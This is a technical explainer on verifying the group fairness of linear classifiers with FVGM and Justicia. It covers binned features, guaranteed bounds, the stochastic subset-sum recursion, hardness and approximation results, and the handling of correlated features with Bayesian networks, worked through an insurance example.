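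To test how a verifier handles bins, a user can give every bin of one feature a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, then compute the probability that the total reaches 2. The answer should be 0. A verifier that treats four equally likely bins as independent would return 0.26. Ghosh distributes the code for FVGM and Justicia as a Python library, so users can run the test on the library's core calculation.

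Requiring exactly one bin to be active, using the kind of logical constraint that Ghosh and colleagues suggest for Justicia, does not solve the problem alone. With four equally likely bins, a rule that accepted everyone would get an acceptance rate of 0.42, because the constraint discards the other 58% of the probability. Dividing by the remaining probability corrects the total, but it gives the bins the wrong shares if they are not equally likely. Bins with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would get 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04, so the indicators' probabilities also have to change.

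Sensitive features with several categories must also take exactly one value each. To find the most favoured group, FVGM's basic algorithm instead sets every sensitive indicator with a positive weight to 1 and every one with a negative weight to 0. Suppose that race has five categories with weights 3, 1, 0, −2 and −4. The algorithm would assign two races at once to both the most and the least favoured groups, giving them 4 and −6 points instead of 3 and −4. This mistake exaggerates the disparity, whereas treating income bins as independent hid it.

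### Guaranteed lower and upper bounds

Encoding a classifier with bin averages gives a single estimate of the original classifier's positive-prediction probability, which may be too high or too low. Two other encodings give a range that must contain this probability under the same population model. The FVGM and Justicia papers do not use these two encodings, but the derivation is short.

The lower encoding accepts someone only if the original rule would accept everyone in the same bins. It gives each bin the points for its least favourable edge, which is the lower edge if the feature's weight is positive and the upper edge if it is negative. The upper encoding uses the most favourable edge. Let l be the multiplier and τ the original threshold. Then:

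- lower encoding: multiply each bin's points by l and round down;
- upper encoding: multiply each bin's points by l and round up;
- both encodings: multiply the threshold by l and round up.

Yes-or-no features have no edges, so their weights only need rounding in the same direction.

If the lower encoding accepts a person, their rounded total is at least lτ. Their true score multiplied by l is at least as large, because the choice of edge and the rounding could only lower the total. So the original rule accepts them too.

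Now suppose the original rule accepts a person. Their true score multiplied by l is then at least lτ, and the upper encoding's total is at least as large as that scaled score. Because the total is a whole number, it is also at least lτ rounded up, so the upper encoding accepts them. The threshold can be rounded up in both encodings because no whole number lies between lτ and the next integer.

For every group a, it follows that

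Pr[lower encoding accepts | a] ≤ p(a) ≤ Pr[upper encoding accepts | a].

The end bins need a separate rule if the feature has no known limits. A bin for incomes of 0.9 or more has no upper edge, so the upper encoding must count everyone in it as accepted. The bottom bin has no lower edge, so the lower encoding must count everyone in it as rejected. For a feature with a negative weight, the two end bins swap roles. The sum over bins uses a chance of 1 or 0 for such a bin. This widens the range by at most the probability of the end bin, so placing the outermost cuts where few people lie beyond them limits the widening.

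With ten bins and a multiplier of 100, the bounds for the insurance rule are 0.08 to 0.40 for older applicants and 0.74 to 0.96 for younger ones. The disparate impact ratio must then lie between 0.08/0.96 and 0.40/0.74, or from 0.08 to 0.54. This range is wide, but it shows that the rule fails a requirement of 0.8. With 100 bins, the range narrows to about 0.22 to 0.26 for older applicants and about 0.26 to 0.31 for the ratio.

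The guarantee covers only errors from binning and rounding. It depends on the population model giving the right probability for each combination of bins, and if those probabilities are wrong, the true value can fall outside the range.

### Checking the encoded classifier

The most direct check is to run the original and encoded classifiers on the same people and compare their decisions, which does not require true labels. The check should exclude people whose data was used to choose the bins and multiplier, because including them will tend to slightly overstate how often the classifiers agree.

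The comparison between the original and encoded classifiers should be repeated within each compound group, because one group's acceptance rate can change substantially even when overall agreement is high. Suppose that a dataset has 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and the encoded classifier wrongly rejects 20 people, all from the smaller group. The two classifiers agree on 98% of people, but the smaller group's acceptance rate has fallen by 0.2. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections should be counted separately, because a group with 30 of each keeps the same acceptance rate even though 60 decisions have changed.

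Small errors also matter more when they go in opposite directions. In the ten-bin version of the insurance rule with a multiplier of 100, the older group's rate is 0.04 too low and the younger group's is 0.03 too high. Together these errors lower the disparate impact ratio from 0.28 to 0.22.

Another check is to increase both the number of bins and the multiplier until the answer stops changing. With four bins, raising only the multiplier from 10 to 100 leaves the ratio at 0.11, which could look like the final answer even though it is still far from 0.28. Raising the number of bins to 10, 20 and 40 gives ratios of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.29.

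Using more bins also requires more data if the bin probabilities come from counts. A group of 200 people averages 20 per bin with ten bins but only 5 with forty, and fewer still for each combination of income and fitness bins. If the result keeps changing as the bins get narrower, the cause may be noise in these counts. Recomputing the result on resampled data with the bins fixed shows how large that noise is.

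## Finding the two probabilities when features are independent

If a classifier has only yes-or-no features and whole-number weights, a verifier can find p_max and p_min with simple arithmetic. The arithmetic is easiest under the independent model, which assigns each feature the same probability for everybody. Ghosh and colleagues solve this case first and then extend FVGM to correlated features.

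### The stochastic subset-sum problem

The subset-sum problem asks whether any selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. In the stochastic version that Ghosh and colleagues define, chance makes the selection. Given yes-or-no variables B₁, …, Bₙ with whole-number weights w₁, …, wₙ and a threshold τ, the task is to compute

Pr[w₁B₁ + … + wₙBₙ ≥ τ].

For a fairness verifier, the variables are the classifier's features. The ordinary features are random, and feature i equals 1 with a known probability pᵢ. The program chooses the values of the sensitive features to make the probability as high as possible when finding p_max and as low as possible when finding p_min.

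### The sign rule

When the features are independent, the program can choose these values using only the signs of the weights. To find p_max, it sets each sensitive feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if its weight is negative. To find p_min, it does the reverse.

To prove this, let T be the total points from the ordinary features, and let F(t) = Pr[T ≥ t]. The sensitive features have weights v₁, v₂, … and values a₁, a₂, …

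1. A member of group a gets a yes when T ≥ τ − (v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …). In the independent model T has the same distribution in every group, so p(a) = F(τ − (v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …)).
2. F(t) never rises as t rises, because anyone who reaches a higher total also reaches every lower one. The group with the most points from its sensitive features therefore has the highest positive-prediction probability.
3. Each term vⱼaⱼ is either vⱼ or 0, so it is largest with aⱼ = 1 if vⱼ is positive and with aⱼ = 0 if vⱼ is negative. The program can make all these choices at once, and together they give the largest possible sum.

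Exchanging "most" and "largest" for "fewest" and "smallest" proves the rule for p_min.

Only step 1 uses the population model, and it doesn't require full independence. The rule holds even if the ordinary features are correlated with one another, as long as T has the same distribution in every group. It can fail when that distribution differs between groups, as it does in the insurance example. Step 3 assumes that each sensitive indicator can be 0 or 1 regardless of the others, so for race the program should instead pick the single category with the largest or smallest weight.

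Ten yes-or-no sensitive features make 1,024 compound groups, but with this rule, finding the most favoured one takes only ten comparisons with zero.

It also gives a simple formula for the demographic parity gap. If V⁺ is the sum of the positive sensitive weights and V⁻ the sum of the negative ones, then

p_max − p_min = Pr[τ − V⁺ ≤ T < τ − V⁻].

The gap is the share of people whose ordinary features leave them so close to the threshold that their group can decide the outcome.

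### The recursion

FVGM goes through the features one at a time and keeps track of how many points a person still needs. Let dp(i, t) be the probability that features i to n supply at least t points. The final answer is dp(1, τ), and the program computes it from these three cases:

- if feature i is sensitive and the program is looking for p_max, dp(i, t) = dp(i + 1, t − max(wᵢ, 0));
- if feature i is sensitive and the program is looking for p_min, dp(i, t) = dp(i + 1, t − min(wᵢ, 0));
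- if feature i is random, dp(i, t) = pᵢ · dp(i + 1, t − wᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) · dp(i + 1, t).

The cases for sensitive features express the sign rule as a formula. In the random case, a person who has the feature needs t − wᵢ points, while a person who lacks it still needs t. If wᵢ is negative, having the feature raises the number of points needed.

The recursion stops as soon as the outcome is certain:

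- if t is no more than the sum of the negative weights, the probability is 1, because even the worst combination of features gives enough points;
- if t is more than the sum of the positive weights, the probability is 0, because even the best combination gives too few;
- if no features remain, the probability is 1 when t ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise.

The program stores every dp(i, t) it computes. Different combinations of features often leave a person needing the same number of points, and the program then looks up the stored result instead of recomputing it. This technique is called dynamic programming.

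### A worked example

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the method with a classifier that predicts 1 when P + Q + R − S ≥ 2. P is the sensitive feature, and the others are random, with Pr[Q] = 0.4, Pr[R] = 0.5 and Pr[S] = 0.3. The features come in the order P, Q, R, S, so dp(3, t) is the probability that R − S ≥ t.

P has a positive weight, so the program sets P = 1 to find the maximum. One point is then still needed, and p_max = dp(2, 1). The program works down to the last feature and fills in the values on the way back:

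| Entry | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| dp(4, −1) | S can take away at most one point, so success is certain | 1 |
| dp(4, 0) | 0.3 · 0 + 0.7 · 1 | 0.7 |
| dp(3, 0) | 0.5 · dp(4, −1) + 0.5 · dp(4, 0) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.7 | 0.85 |
| dp(4, 1) | S cannot add a point, so success is impossible | 0 |
| dp(3, 1) | 0.5 · dp(4, 0) + 0.5 · dp(4, 1) = 0.5 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0 | 0.35 |
| dp(2, 1) | 0.4 · dp(3, 0) + 0.6 · dp(3, 1) = 0.4 · 0.85 + 0.6 · 0.35 | 0.55 |

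The program computes dp(4, 0) once and uses it twice. Someone with Q but not R and someone with R but not Q both need 0 more points when the program reaches S, so the rest of the calculation is the same for both.

For the minimum, the program sets P = 0, and two points are still needed:

dp(2, 2) = 0.4 · dp(3, 1) + 0.6 · dp(3, 2) = 0.4 · 0.35 + 0.6 · 0 = 0.14.

A program that kept the earlier table would already have dp(3, 1), and dp(3, 2) is 0 because R and S can supply at most one point. A direct calculation confirms the answer, since a person without P needs both Q and R and must not have S, which has probability 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.14.

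The same calculation can run forwards, building up the distribution of T one feature at a time. After Q, the total is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. After R, it is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. After S, the distribution is:

| Total from Q, R and S | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

People with P need a total of at least 1, which has probability 0.41 + 0.14 = 0.55, and people without P need a total of 2, which has probability 0.14. The gap is 0.41, the probability of a total of exactly 1, which matches the formula.

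The forward version needs to keep only the latest row of probabilities in memory. Its final row gives the positive-prediction probability of every compound group, because groups differ only in the total needed for a positive prediction. FVGM's version, however, skips entries that cannot affect the answer.

### What the calculation costs

Checking every combination of 30 random features would mean checking 2³⁰ cases, or about 1.07 billion. If the weights are whole numbers between −100 and 100, the totals span at most 30 · 100 = 3,000. The stopping rules handle every t outside that range, so the table has at most about 30 · 3,000 = 90,000 entries, each of which takes two multiplications and an addition.

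This bound is generous because the program can reach few values of t at the early features, and few values remain undecided at the late ones. Allowing for both lowers the maximum to about 22,500 entries. Some of the insurance rule's weights exceed 800 after multiplication by 100, and 30 features with weights of up to 853 could need about 770,000 entries by the generous bound.

Ghosh and colleagues state the cost as a lemma. Let n be the number of features, n′ the number of sensitive ones, and w_neg the sum of the negative weights. Let w_∃ be the points that the sensitive features contribute in the search for p_max, and w_∀ the points that they contribute in the search for p_min. Only one of these applies in any run, and the other is zero. The running time is then

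O((n − n′) · (τ + |w_neg| − w_∃ − w_∀) + n′),

and the memory needed is the same without the final n′. In words, the time is proportional to the number of random features multiplied by a range of thresholds, plus one step for each sensitive feature.

The range follows from the difference between the points still needed and the lowest total that the remaining features could give. Once the sensitive features are set, this difference is at most τ + |w_neg| − w_∃ − w_∀, and the program can stop when it reaches zero. Having a feature with a positive weight reduces the difference, as does lacking one with a negative weight. Otherwise it stays the same. The difference therefore never grows, so the number of undecided entries for each feature is at most the starting difference.

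The argument works only if the stopping rules add up the weights of the *remaining* features. Ghosh and colleagues define the sums over all features, which still gives correct answers but can make the search much longer than the lemma's bound. For example, ten random features could have weights −1, −2, −4, and so on to −512, with a threshold of −1,022. The classifier then rejects only people who have all ten features. The lemma's bound is about 10 entries, and the program needs exactly 10 with sums over the remaining features. With sums over all features it needs 1,023, because every combination leads to a different t and none triggers a stopping rule before the last feature. Keeping a running sum for each position in the list fixes this with almost no extra computation.

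This running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the size of the weights but not in their number of digits. A multiplier ten times larger therefore makes the table about ten times as long. But the table never has more entries than there are combinations to check, so apart from storing and looking up results, the method takes no more work than plain enumeration.

The order of the features affects the speed but not the answer. Ghosh and colleagues put the sensitive features first, so that the program handles each of them only once, rather than once for every total that earlier random features could produce. They then sort the random features by weight, from largest to smallest if τ ≤ (w_pos − w_neg)/2 and from smallest to largest otherwise, where w_pos is the sum of the positive weights. They explain that a threshold below this cut-off is closer to w_pos than to w_neg.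 This is not always true, because the midpoint is (w_pos + w_neg)/2 and a threshold below it is closer to w_neg. The ordering still makes sense for a low threshold, because when large positive weights come first, a few features can lower t enough to make a yes certain.

Computers round the probabilities to about 16 digits, so even an exact verifier has tiny arithmetic errors. They stay tiny because the recursion only multiplies and adds nonnegative numbers. Feng and Jin (2024) point out in *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Subquadratic Time* that rounding does little harm in a similar table of counts. They add that it would cause trouble for the fast Fourier transform, a common shortcut for combining such tables, because the transform relies on large numbers cancelling out.

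### Why no method is fast in every case

A verifier that kept 20-digit weights for 100 features could use neither approach. Enumeration would involve about 10³⁰ combinations, and the range of possible totals would be about 10²². Researchers do not expect an exact method to be fast for all such inputs, because the problem includes a counting problem known to be hard.

The counting knapsack problem is to count the selections of items that weigh at most C in total, given items with non-negative weights and a knapsack with capacity C. It belongs to #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a puzzle when any proposed solution is quick to check. It is also #P-complete, which means that every other problem in #P can be converted into it in time polynomial in the length of the input. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore give a polynomial-time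 way to count the solutions to every such puzzle, and would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

A linear classifier's inequality turns into a knapsack when features with positive weights are replaced by their opposites. With P = 1, the example requires Q + R − S ≥ 1, which is the same as

(1 − Q) + (1 − R) + S ≤ 1.

So a person with P gets a yes if at most one of these is true: they lack Q, they lack R, or they have S. In general, each random feature's converted weight is the absolute value of its original weight, and the capacity is w_pos − τ, where w_pos counts only the random features and τ is the threshold left after the sensitive features are set.

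In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) fix some of a linear classifier's yes-or-no features and prove that counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes is #P-complete. A fairness verifier faces almost exactly the same problem. If the fixed features are the sensitive ones, and the others are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, then p(a) is this count divided by the total number of ways to fill in those other features. The stochastic subset-sum problem allows any probabilities, so it is at least as hard.

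For a decision tree, Barceló and colleagues show that the same count takes polynomial time. Each path through a tree tests a few conditions, and the program can add up the paths, which is why the Justicia insurance tree was easy to check by hand. The counting problem is in the same complexity class for linear classifiers and neural networks, although linear classifiers are often considered easier to interpret.

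Computing the exact probability is also hard without binning. Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, cites a 1988 proof by Dyer and Frieze that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in #P, when the features are continuous and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The hardness results don't rule out exact verification in practice, because they allow weights with many digits, while FVGM multiplies weights by at most 100 before rounding them.

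### Approximation with a guaranteed relative error

Users who need weights with many digits can give up a little accuracy. Several algorithms estimate the number of knapsack solutions to within a chosen relative error ε, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, an estimate of a probability of 0.001 is off by at most 0.00001.

Simple random sampling cannot offer this efficiently. Li and Shi (2013) explain in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for Approximating a Sum of Random Variables* that the number of samples has to grow as the probability shrinks, and the probability can be exponentially small. If a group's chance of a yes is one in a million, a million samples contain one yes on average.

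Relative error suits the disparate impact ratio, which divides by p_max and can depend on a very small p_min. If an algorithm never underestimates a probability and overestimates it by at most 1%, a computed ratio of 0.80 means that the true ratio is between 0.792 and 0.808.

#### Shrinking the table

Two groups independently found the first deterministic algorithms of this kind in 2010. Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda (2010), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions*, swap the roles of capacity and number of solutions in the exact table. The exact table stores the number of solutions for each capacity. Keeping only some capacities, even closely spaced ones, could make the counts very inaccurate, because a tiny change in capacity can change the number of solutions by a large factor. Stefankovic and colleagues instead store, for each number of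 solutions, the smallest capacity that allows that many. They can then keep only some of the numbers, each larger than the last by a factor of 1 + ε/(n + 1). Each feature adds at most one such factor to the error, so the total error stays close to ε, and the size of the table does not depend on the weights.

Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, keep a table much like FVGM's but merge neighbouring entries. Working backwards from the last feature, they group partial totals that leave nearly the same chance of staying within the capacity. This chance can only fall as the partial total rises, so each group is an unbroken range, and a binary search finds where it ends without checking every total.

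The exact table is often smaller than the approximate one. For 30 features and an error of 1%, the method of Stefankovic and colleagues needs about 1.9 million entries, while the exact table needs at most 90,000 with weights of up to 100. By the same upper bound, the exact table becomes larger only when weights exceed about 2,000. The approximate table also takes more work per entry. For most of FVGM's usual settings, computing the exact answer therefore takes less work than approximating it.

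#### Which populations the algorithms cover

Most of these algorithms count solutions, which is the same as computing a probability when every ordinary feature is a fair coin toss. Real features rarely take each value with probability exactly one half, so results that allow other distributions are the important ones for fairness verification.

The algorithm of Gopalan and colleagues works for independent yes-or-no features with any probabilities, the case FVGM's table handles. It also works for some correlated features, including those where the probability of a combination depends only on how many features are present.

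Li and Shi extend the approach to independent features that take any whole-number values. This suits binned features, because the algorithm can treat all the bins of a feature as one variable. However, the algorithm takes longer to run, and its running time grows with log²(1/Δ), where Δ is the probability that every feature takes its lowest value. If the features are 30 fair coin tosses, Δ is about one in a billion.

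Later work has focused on speed. *A Faster FPTAS for #Knapsack* (Gawrychowski, Markin and Weimann, 2018) reduced the running time's dependence on the number of features from n³ to n^2.5. Its algorithm splits the items into two halves, solves each half and combines the results. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) lowered the dependence to n^2.4. Its algorithm sorts the items by weight and assigns them alternately to two sets. In nearly all solutions the two sets then contribute similar amounts, so the algorithm can skip most of the unbalanced pairings when it combines the sets' results.

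Feng and Jin's algorithm is faster still but uses random sampling. It refines Dyer's 2003 method, which rounds the weights to small whole numbers and counts the solutions to the rounded problem exactly. To correct for the rounding, the method draws some of those solutions at random and multiplies the count by the fraction that also solve the original problem. FVGM also rounds the weights and counts exactly, but it has no correction step.

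| Algorithm | Random sampling? | Running time, without logarithmic factors | Ordinary features covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefankovic and colleagues | no | n³/ε | fair coin tosses |
| Gopalan and colleagues | no | n³/ε | independent with any probabilities; some correlated |
| Li and Shi | no | n³ · log²(1/Δ)/ε² | independent with whole-number values |
| Gawrychowski and colleagues | no | n^2.5/ε^1.5 | fair coin tosses; equally likely whole numbers |
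| Feng and Jin | yes | n^1.5/ε² | fair coin tosses |
| Jin and colleagues | no | n^2.4/ε^1.4 | fair coin tosses |

The 2026 improvement matters more for theory than for fairness verification. With 100 features, n^2.4 is smaller than n^2.5 by a factor of only about 1.6, which the omitted factors could easily outweigh. The theorem also covers only fair coin tosses, so anyone building a verifier with a deterministic guarantee for unequal probabilities would still start from the algorithms of 2010 and 2013.

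For continuous features that are uniform between 0 and 1, Gunluk gives a deterministic algorithm that lays a grid over the space of possible people and approximately counts the grid points that satisfy the inequality. This is a form of binning, and Gunluk proves how fine the grid must be for a given relative error. Ando and Kijima had already solved this case by another method in 2016. Gunluk's main contribution is to extend the grid approach to certain curved boundaries.

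#### The gap is harder to approximate than the ratio

If p_max and p_min each have a relative error of at most ε, the demographic parity gap can have an absolute error of up to 2ε. This accuracy is usually enough to check the gap against a tolerance such as 0.15. A small relative error in the gap is much harder to guarantee, even when the features are fair coin tosses.

Suppose there is one sensitive feature, with weight 1. The gap then reduces to Pr[T = τ − 1], which is zero only if no selection of the ordinary weights sums to exactly τ − 1. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the original subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. An estimate with a guaranteed relative error below 100% would have to be zero when the gap is zero and positive otherwise, so computing one would solve that problem. Gunluk uses a similar argument to rule out such estimates for inequalities with both a lower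 and an upper limit, unless P = NP.

An approximate verifier with long weights therefore cannot reliably distinguish a tiny gap from zero. With small weights, the exact table can be used to distinguish them, because the gap is zero when no achievable total lies between the thresholds for the most and least favoured groups.

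## Finding the two probabilities when features are correlated

The single table and the sign rule both require every group to have the same feature probabilities. If the probabilities differ between groups, a verifier can repeat the calculation for each group. If features also depend on one another within a group, the verifier has to track some feature values as well as the points a person still needs.

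### One run per group

Because the group-conditional model has no dependence within a group, the earlier recursion works for each group a with small changes:

1. Subtract the group's points from the threshold, which leaves τₐ = τ − (v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …).
2. Set each ordinary feature's probability to its value in that group, pᵢ = Pr[Xᵢ = 1 | a].
3. Run the recursion on the ordinary features to get p(a) = Pr[w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … ≥ τₐ | a].

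After the last group, p_max is the highest result and p_min is the lowest. The program lists the groups itself, so it can list each race once and leave out combinations with two races or none.

Take the rule P + Q + R − S ≥ 2 again, and suppose that people with P have Q with probability 0.6 and people without P have it with probability 0.3. R and S are as before, so the entries dp(3, 0) = 0.85, dp(3, 1) = 0.35 and dp(3, 2) = 0 still hold. The two groups' probabilities are

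p(P) = 0.6 · 0.85 + 0.4 · 0.35 = 0.65,

p(not P) = 0.3 · 0.35 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.105.

Ghosh and colleagues, who use this example for FVGM, print the second figure as 0.11. If a third of the population has P, the overall probability of Q is still 0.4, as in the independent version, which gave 0.55 and 0.14. Ignoring the link between P and Q would therefore reduce the demographic parity gap from 0.545 to 0.41 and raise the disparate impact ratio from 0.16 to 0.25.

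The total computation is the work for one table multiplied by the number of groups. For 30 ordinary features with weights of up to 100, one table has at most about 22,500 entries, so 40 groups need at most 900,000. Ten yes-or-no sensitive features make 1,024 groups and up to 23 million entries, which is still manageable. Twenty such features make about a million groups and up to 24 billion entries. With that many groups, most will have no members in an ordinary dataset, so the group-conditional model will have no probabilities for them.

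If a sensitive feature has no influence on the ordinary features, the program can set it by the sign of its weight and run the table only for combinations of the other sensitive features.

Justicia's one-by-one mode works the same way but uses a satisfiability solver instead of the table. Ghosh and colleagues state in a lemma that this mode and Justicia's faster mode return the same maximum and minimum. The lemma holds only if every group has the same feature probabilities, and in the insurance example they differ.

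### Adding a Bayesian network

With a Bayesian network, a feature's probability can depend on other ordinary features, so the recursion has to remember their values. FVGM adds a third argument, u, which lists the values chosen so far for features in the network. For an ordinary feature i in the network,

dp(i, t, u) = q · dp(i + 1, t − wᵢ, u with feature i = 1) + (1 − q) · dp(i + 1, t, u with feature i = 0),

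where q is the probability that feature i equals 1 given its parents' values in u. The program can look up q only if it has already reached the parents, so it sorts the features to put parents before children. A network has no cycles, so such an order always exists.

FVGM's full order is:

1. sensitive features in the network;
2. other sensitive features;
3. ordinary features in the network;
4. other ordinary features.

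The program tries every combination of values for the features in the network and does not store those results. The features in the last step are independent of everything else, so for them it keeps the ordinary table, indexed only by i and t. Each combination v of the ordinary network features ends with a lookup in that table. For a group a, the calculation amounts to

p(a) = Σᵥ Pr[v | a] · F(τₐ − points from v),

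where F(t) is the probability that the features outside the network supply at least t points.

In Ghosh and colleagues' version of the example, the network contains only P and Q, with an arrow from P to Q. The program tries both values of each, looks up dp(3, 0), dp(3, 1) and dp(3, 2), and again gets 0.65 and 0.105. The network adds nothing to the group-by-group method here because its only link is between a sensitive feature and an ordinary one.

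An arrow from Q to R makes a difference. Suppose that R has probability 0.7 among people with Q and 0.3 among people without it. When the program reaches R, there are four cases:

| Person | Points needed from R and S | Chance of reaching them |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0 | 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.91 |
| P, not Q | 1 | 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Q, not P | 1 | 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49 |
| neither | 2 | 0 |

The two people in the middle rows both need one point, but the one with Q is more likely to get it. In the earlier table they shared the entry dp(3, 1), and now they can't. The results are

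p(P) = 0.6 · 0.91 + 0.4 · 0.21 = 0.63,

p(not P) = 0.3 · 0.49 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.147.

The group-conditional model would use the average probability of R in each group (0.54 with P and 0.42 without) and get 0.668 and 0.088 for the two probabilities. Its disparate impact ratio would be 0.13, while the true ratio is 0.23. In this case, ignoring the dependence within groups makes the rule look less fair than it is.

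Ghosh and colleagues state the cost in a second lemma. Let |V| be the number of features in the network, sensitive ones included, and n″ the number of sensitive features outside it. The running time is

O(2^|V| + (n − n″ − |V|) · (τ + |w_neg| − w′_∃ − w′_∀) + n″),

where w′_∃ and w′_∀ are the points from sensitive features outside the network in the searches for p_max and p_min. The middle term is the old pseudo-polynomial cost, now only for ordinary features outside the network. The memory needed is also pseudo-polynomial, because the program doesn't store the combinations it tries.

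The first term soon dominates, because a network of 20 yes-or-no features has about a million combinations and one of 30 has about 1.07 billion. Binning makes this worse. Ten continuous features with ten bins each become 100 indicators, which have about 10³⁰ combinations, although only ten billion of them put each feature in exactly one bin. A program can skip any branch with probability zero, but that helps only if the network assigns zero probability to a feature being in more than one bin.

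### Why the program has to try every group

In a network, a sensitive feature can affect the outcome by adding or subtracting its own points and by changing the probabilities of other features. The sign rule accounts only for the feature's own points.

Suppose the rule is P + 3Q ≥ 3, where P is sensitive, and Q has probability 0.2 among people with P and 0.7 among people without it. A person needs two more points if P = 1 and three if P = 0, so in both cases they meet the threshold only if Q = 1. Because P has a positive weight, the sign rule sets P = 1 to find the maximum, and the program returns p_max = 0.2. The true maximum is 0.7, at P = 0, so the sign rule has swapped the most and least favoured groups.

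With only two groups, this mistake is easy to spot because the reported maximum is smaller than the reported minimum. With more groups, it can go unnoticed. Take the rule P₁ + P₂ + 3Q ≥ 3, where P₁ and P₂ are both sensitive. Again, only people with Q get a yes. Let the probability of Q be 0.5 for people with both sensitive features, 0.4 for people with neither, 0.9 for people with only P₁ and 0.1 for people with only P₂. The true gap is 0.8, between the last two groups, but the sign rule compares the first two and gives a gap of 0.1, which would pass a tolerance of 0.15.

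FVGM avoids this by trying both values of every sensitive feature in the network. It keeps the larger result when looking for p_max and the smaller one when looking for p_min. The published formula covers only random features, but the worked example shows this step. FVGM can still use the sign rule for sensitive features outside the network.

The sensitive features must also come first. Ghosh and colleagues present this order as a way to save time, but with a network it can change the answer. Suppose the rule is P + 2Q + R ≥ 2, with the same probabilities for Q as in the first example and an independent R with probability 0.5. People with P get a yes with probability 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6, and people without P with probability 0.7, so p_max is 0.7. The order R, P, Q also puts parents before children, but a program using it would choose P separately for each value of R, picking P = 1 for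 people with R and P = 0 for people without. It would report 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.85. Neither group has that probability, because the calculation combines people with P and people without it.

Searching over groups makes the problem harder. Ghosh and colleagues cite a proof that the corresponding satisfiability problem is NP^PP-hard, which roughly means that finding the best group could remain hard even for a computer that could instantly answer questions about each group's probability. In practice there are often few groups, and the ordinary features in the network are the bigger obstacle.

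### Removing arrows

FVGM's running time depends on the number of features in the network, so the simplest way to reduce it is to use a network with fewer features. Removing an arrow helps only if it leaves some feature with no arrows. For example, a chain of 30 features in which each depends only on the one before has 29 arrows, but FVGM would still try all 2³⁰ combinations.

Removing an arrow also introduces an error, which a user can bound in advance. Suppose the user removes the arrow from Q to R and gives everyone in a group that group's average probability of R. No event's probability in the group can then change by more than the average change in the probability of R. Among people with P in the example, that is

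0.6 · |0.7 − 0.54| + 0.4 · |0.3 − 0.54| = 0.192.

The actual change in p(P), from 0.63 to 0.668, is much smaller than the bound. The bound for removing several arrows is the sum of their individual bounds. An arrow with a bound of 0.001 is a good candidate for removal, while one with a bound of 0.192 is worth keeping if the computation remains feasible.

If the network splits into separate pieces, the program can also process them one at a time. A finished piece doesn't affect the probabilities in the next, so the program only needs to store the points. For ten separate pieces of three features each, it tries 10 · 2³ = 80 combinations for each value of t, instead of 2³⁰.

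### Storing only the values that still matter

The same idea works inside a connected network. Once the program has processed all the children of a feature, it can drop that feature's value. In the example with an arrow from Q to R, the program needs the value of Q at R but not at S, so everyone who needs 0 points at S can share the entry dp(4, 0) = 0.7.

Consider a chain of m ordinary features, each depending only on the one before. Let dp(i, t, x) be the probability that features i to m supply at least t points when feature i − 1 has the value x. Then

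dp(i, t, x) = qₓ · dp(i + 1, t − wᵢ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) · dp(i + 1, t, 0),

where qₓ = Pr[Xᵢ = 1 | Xᵢ₋₁ = x]. Everything earlier in the chain affects the remaining features only through x and t, so these entries are safe to store.

If at most W values of t are undecided at each feature, the table has at most 2mW entries, and each takes two multiplications. The running time is O(mW), the same as for independent features apart from a factor of two. For a chain of 30 features with weights of up to 100, the table has at most about 45,000 entries for each group, while FVGM's method would try about 1.07 billion combinations.

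A single variable with k values can represent a feature with k bins. The table then has at most kmW entries with k multiplications each, or k²mW multiplications. The largest weight in the insurance rule at a multiplier of 100 is 853. Ten features with ten bins each and weights of at most 853 each need at most about 8.5 million multiplications, while trying every combination of bins would mean checking ten billion cases.

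For other networks, the program has to carry the value of every earlier feature that has a child later in the order. If there are never more than f of these, the table has at most 2^f · mW entries. The order of the features can change f a lot. Suppose 30 features form 15 pairs, and the first feature in each pair is the parent of the second. If the program goes through the pairs in turn, it carries only one value at a time. Putting all 15 parents first also satisfies FVGM's requirement, but the program then has 15 values to carry, and the bound is 2¹⁴ times as large.

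Limiting the number of parents per feature when learning the network helps, because the values of a feature's parents must all be in memory together, but it does not guarantee a small table. In a 10-by-10 grid where each feature depends on its neighbours above and to the left, no feature has more than two parents, yet going through the grid row by row requires keeping about ten values in memory. This makes the table about 1,000 times larger, but it is still far less work than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

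### A published version from database research

*A Unified Approach to Ranking in Probabilistic Databases* (2009) used this technique more than a decade before FVGM, to rank database records that each exist only with some probability. A record's rank depends on how many higher-scoring records exist, so the algorithm needs the distribution of a sum of correlated yes-or-no variables, each with a weight of 0 or 1. For a chain of m variables, it stores the joint distribution of the running total and the next variable, and takes O(m²) time. This matches the O(mW) above because the total can't exceed m when the weights are 0 or 1. To verify fairness, the algorithm would only have to allow larger and negative weights.

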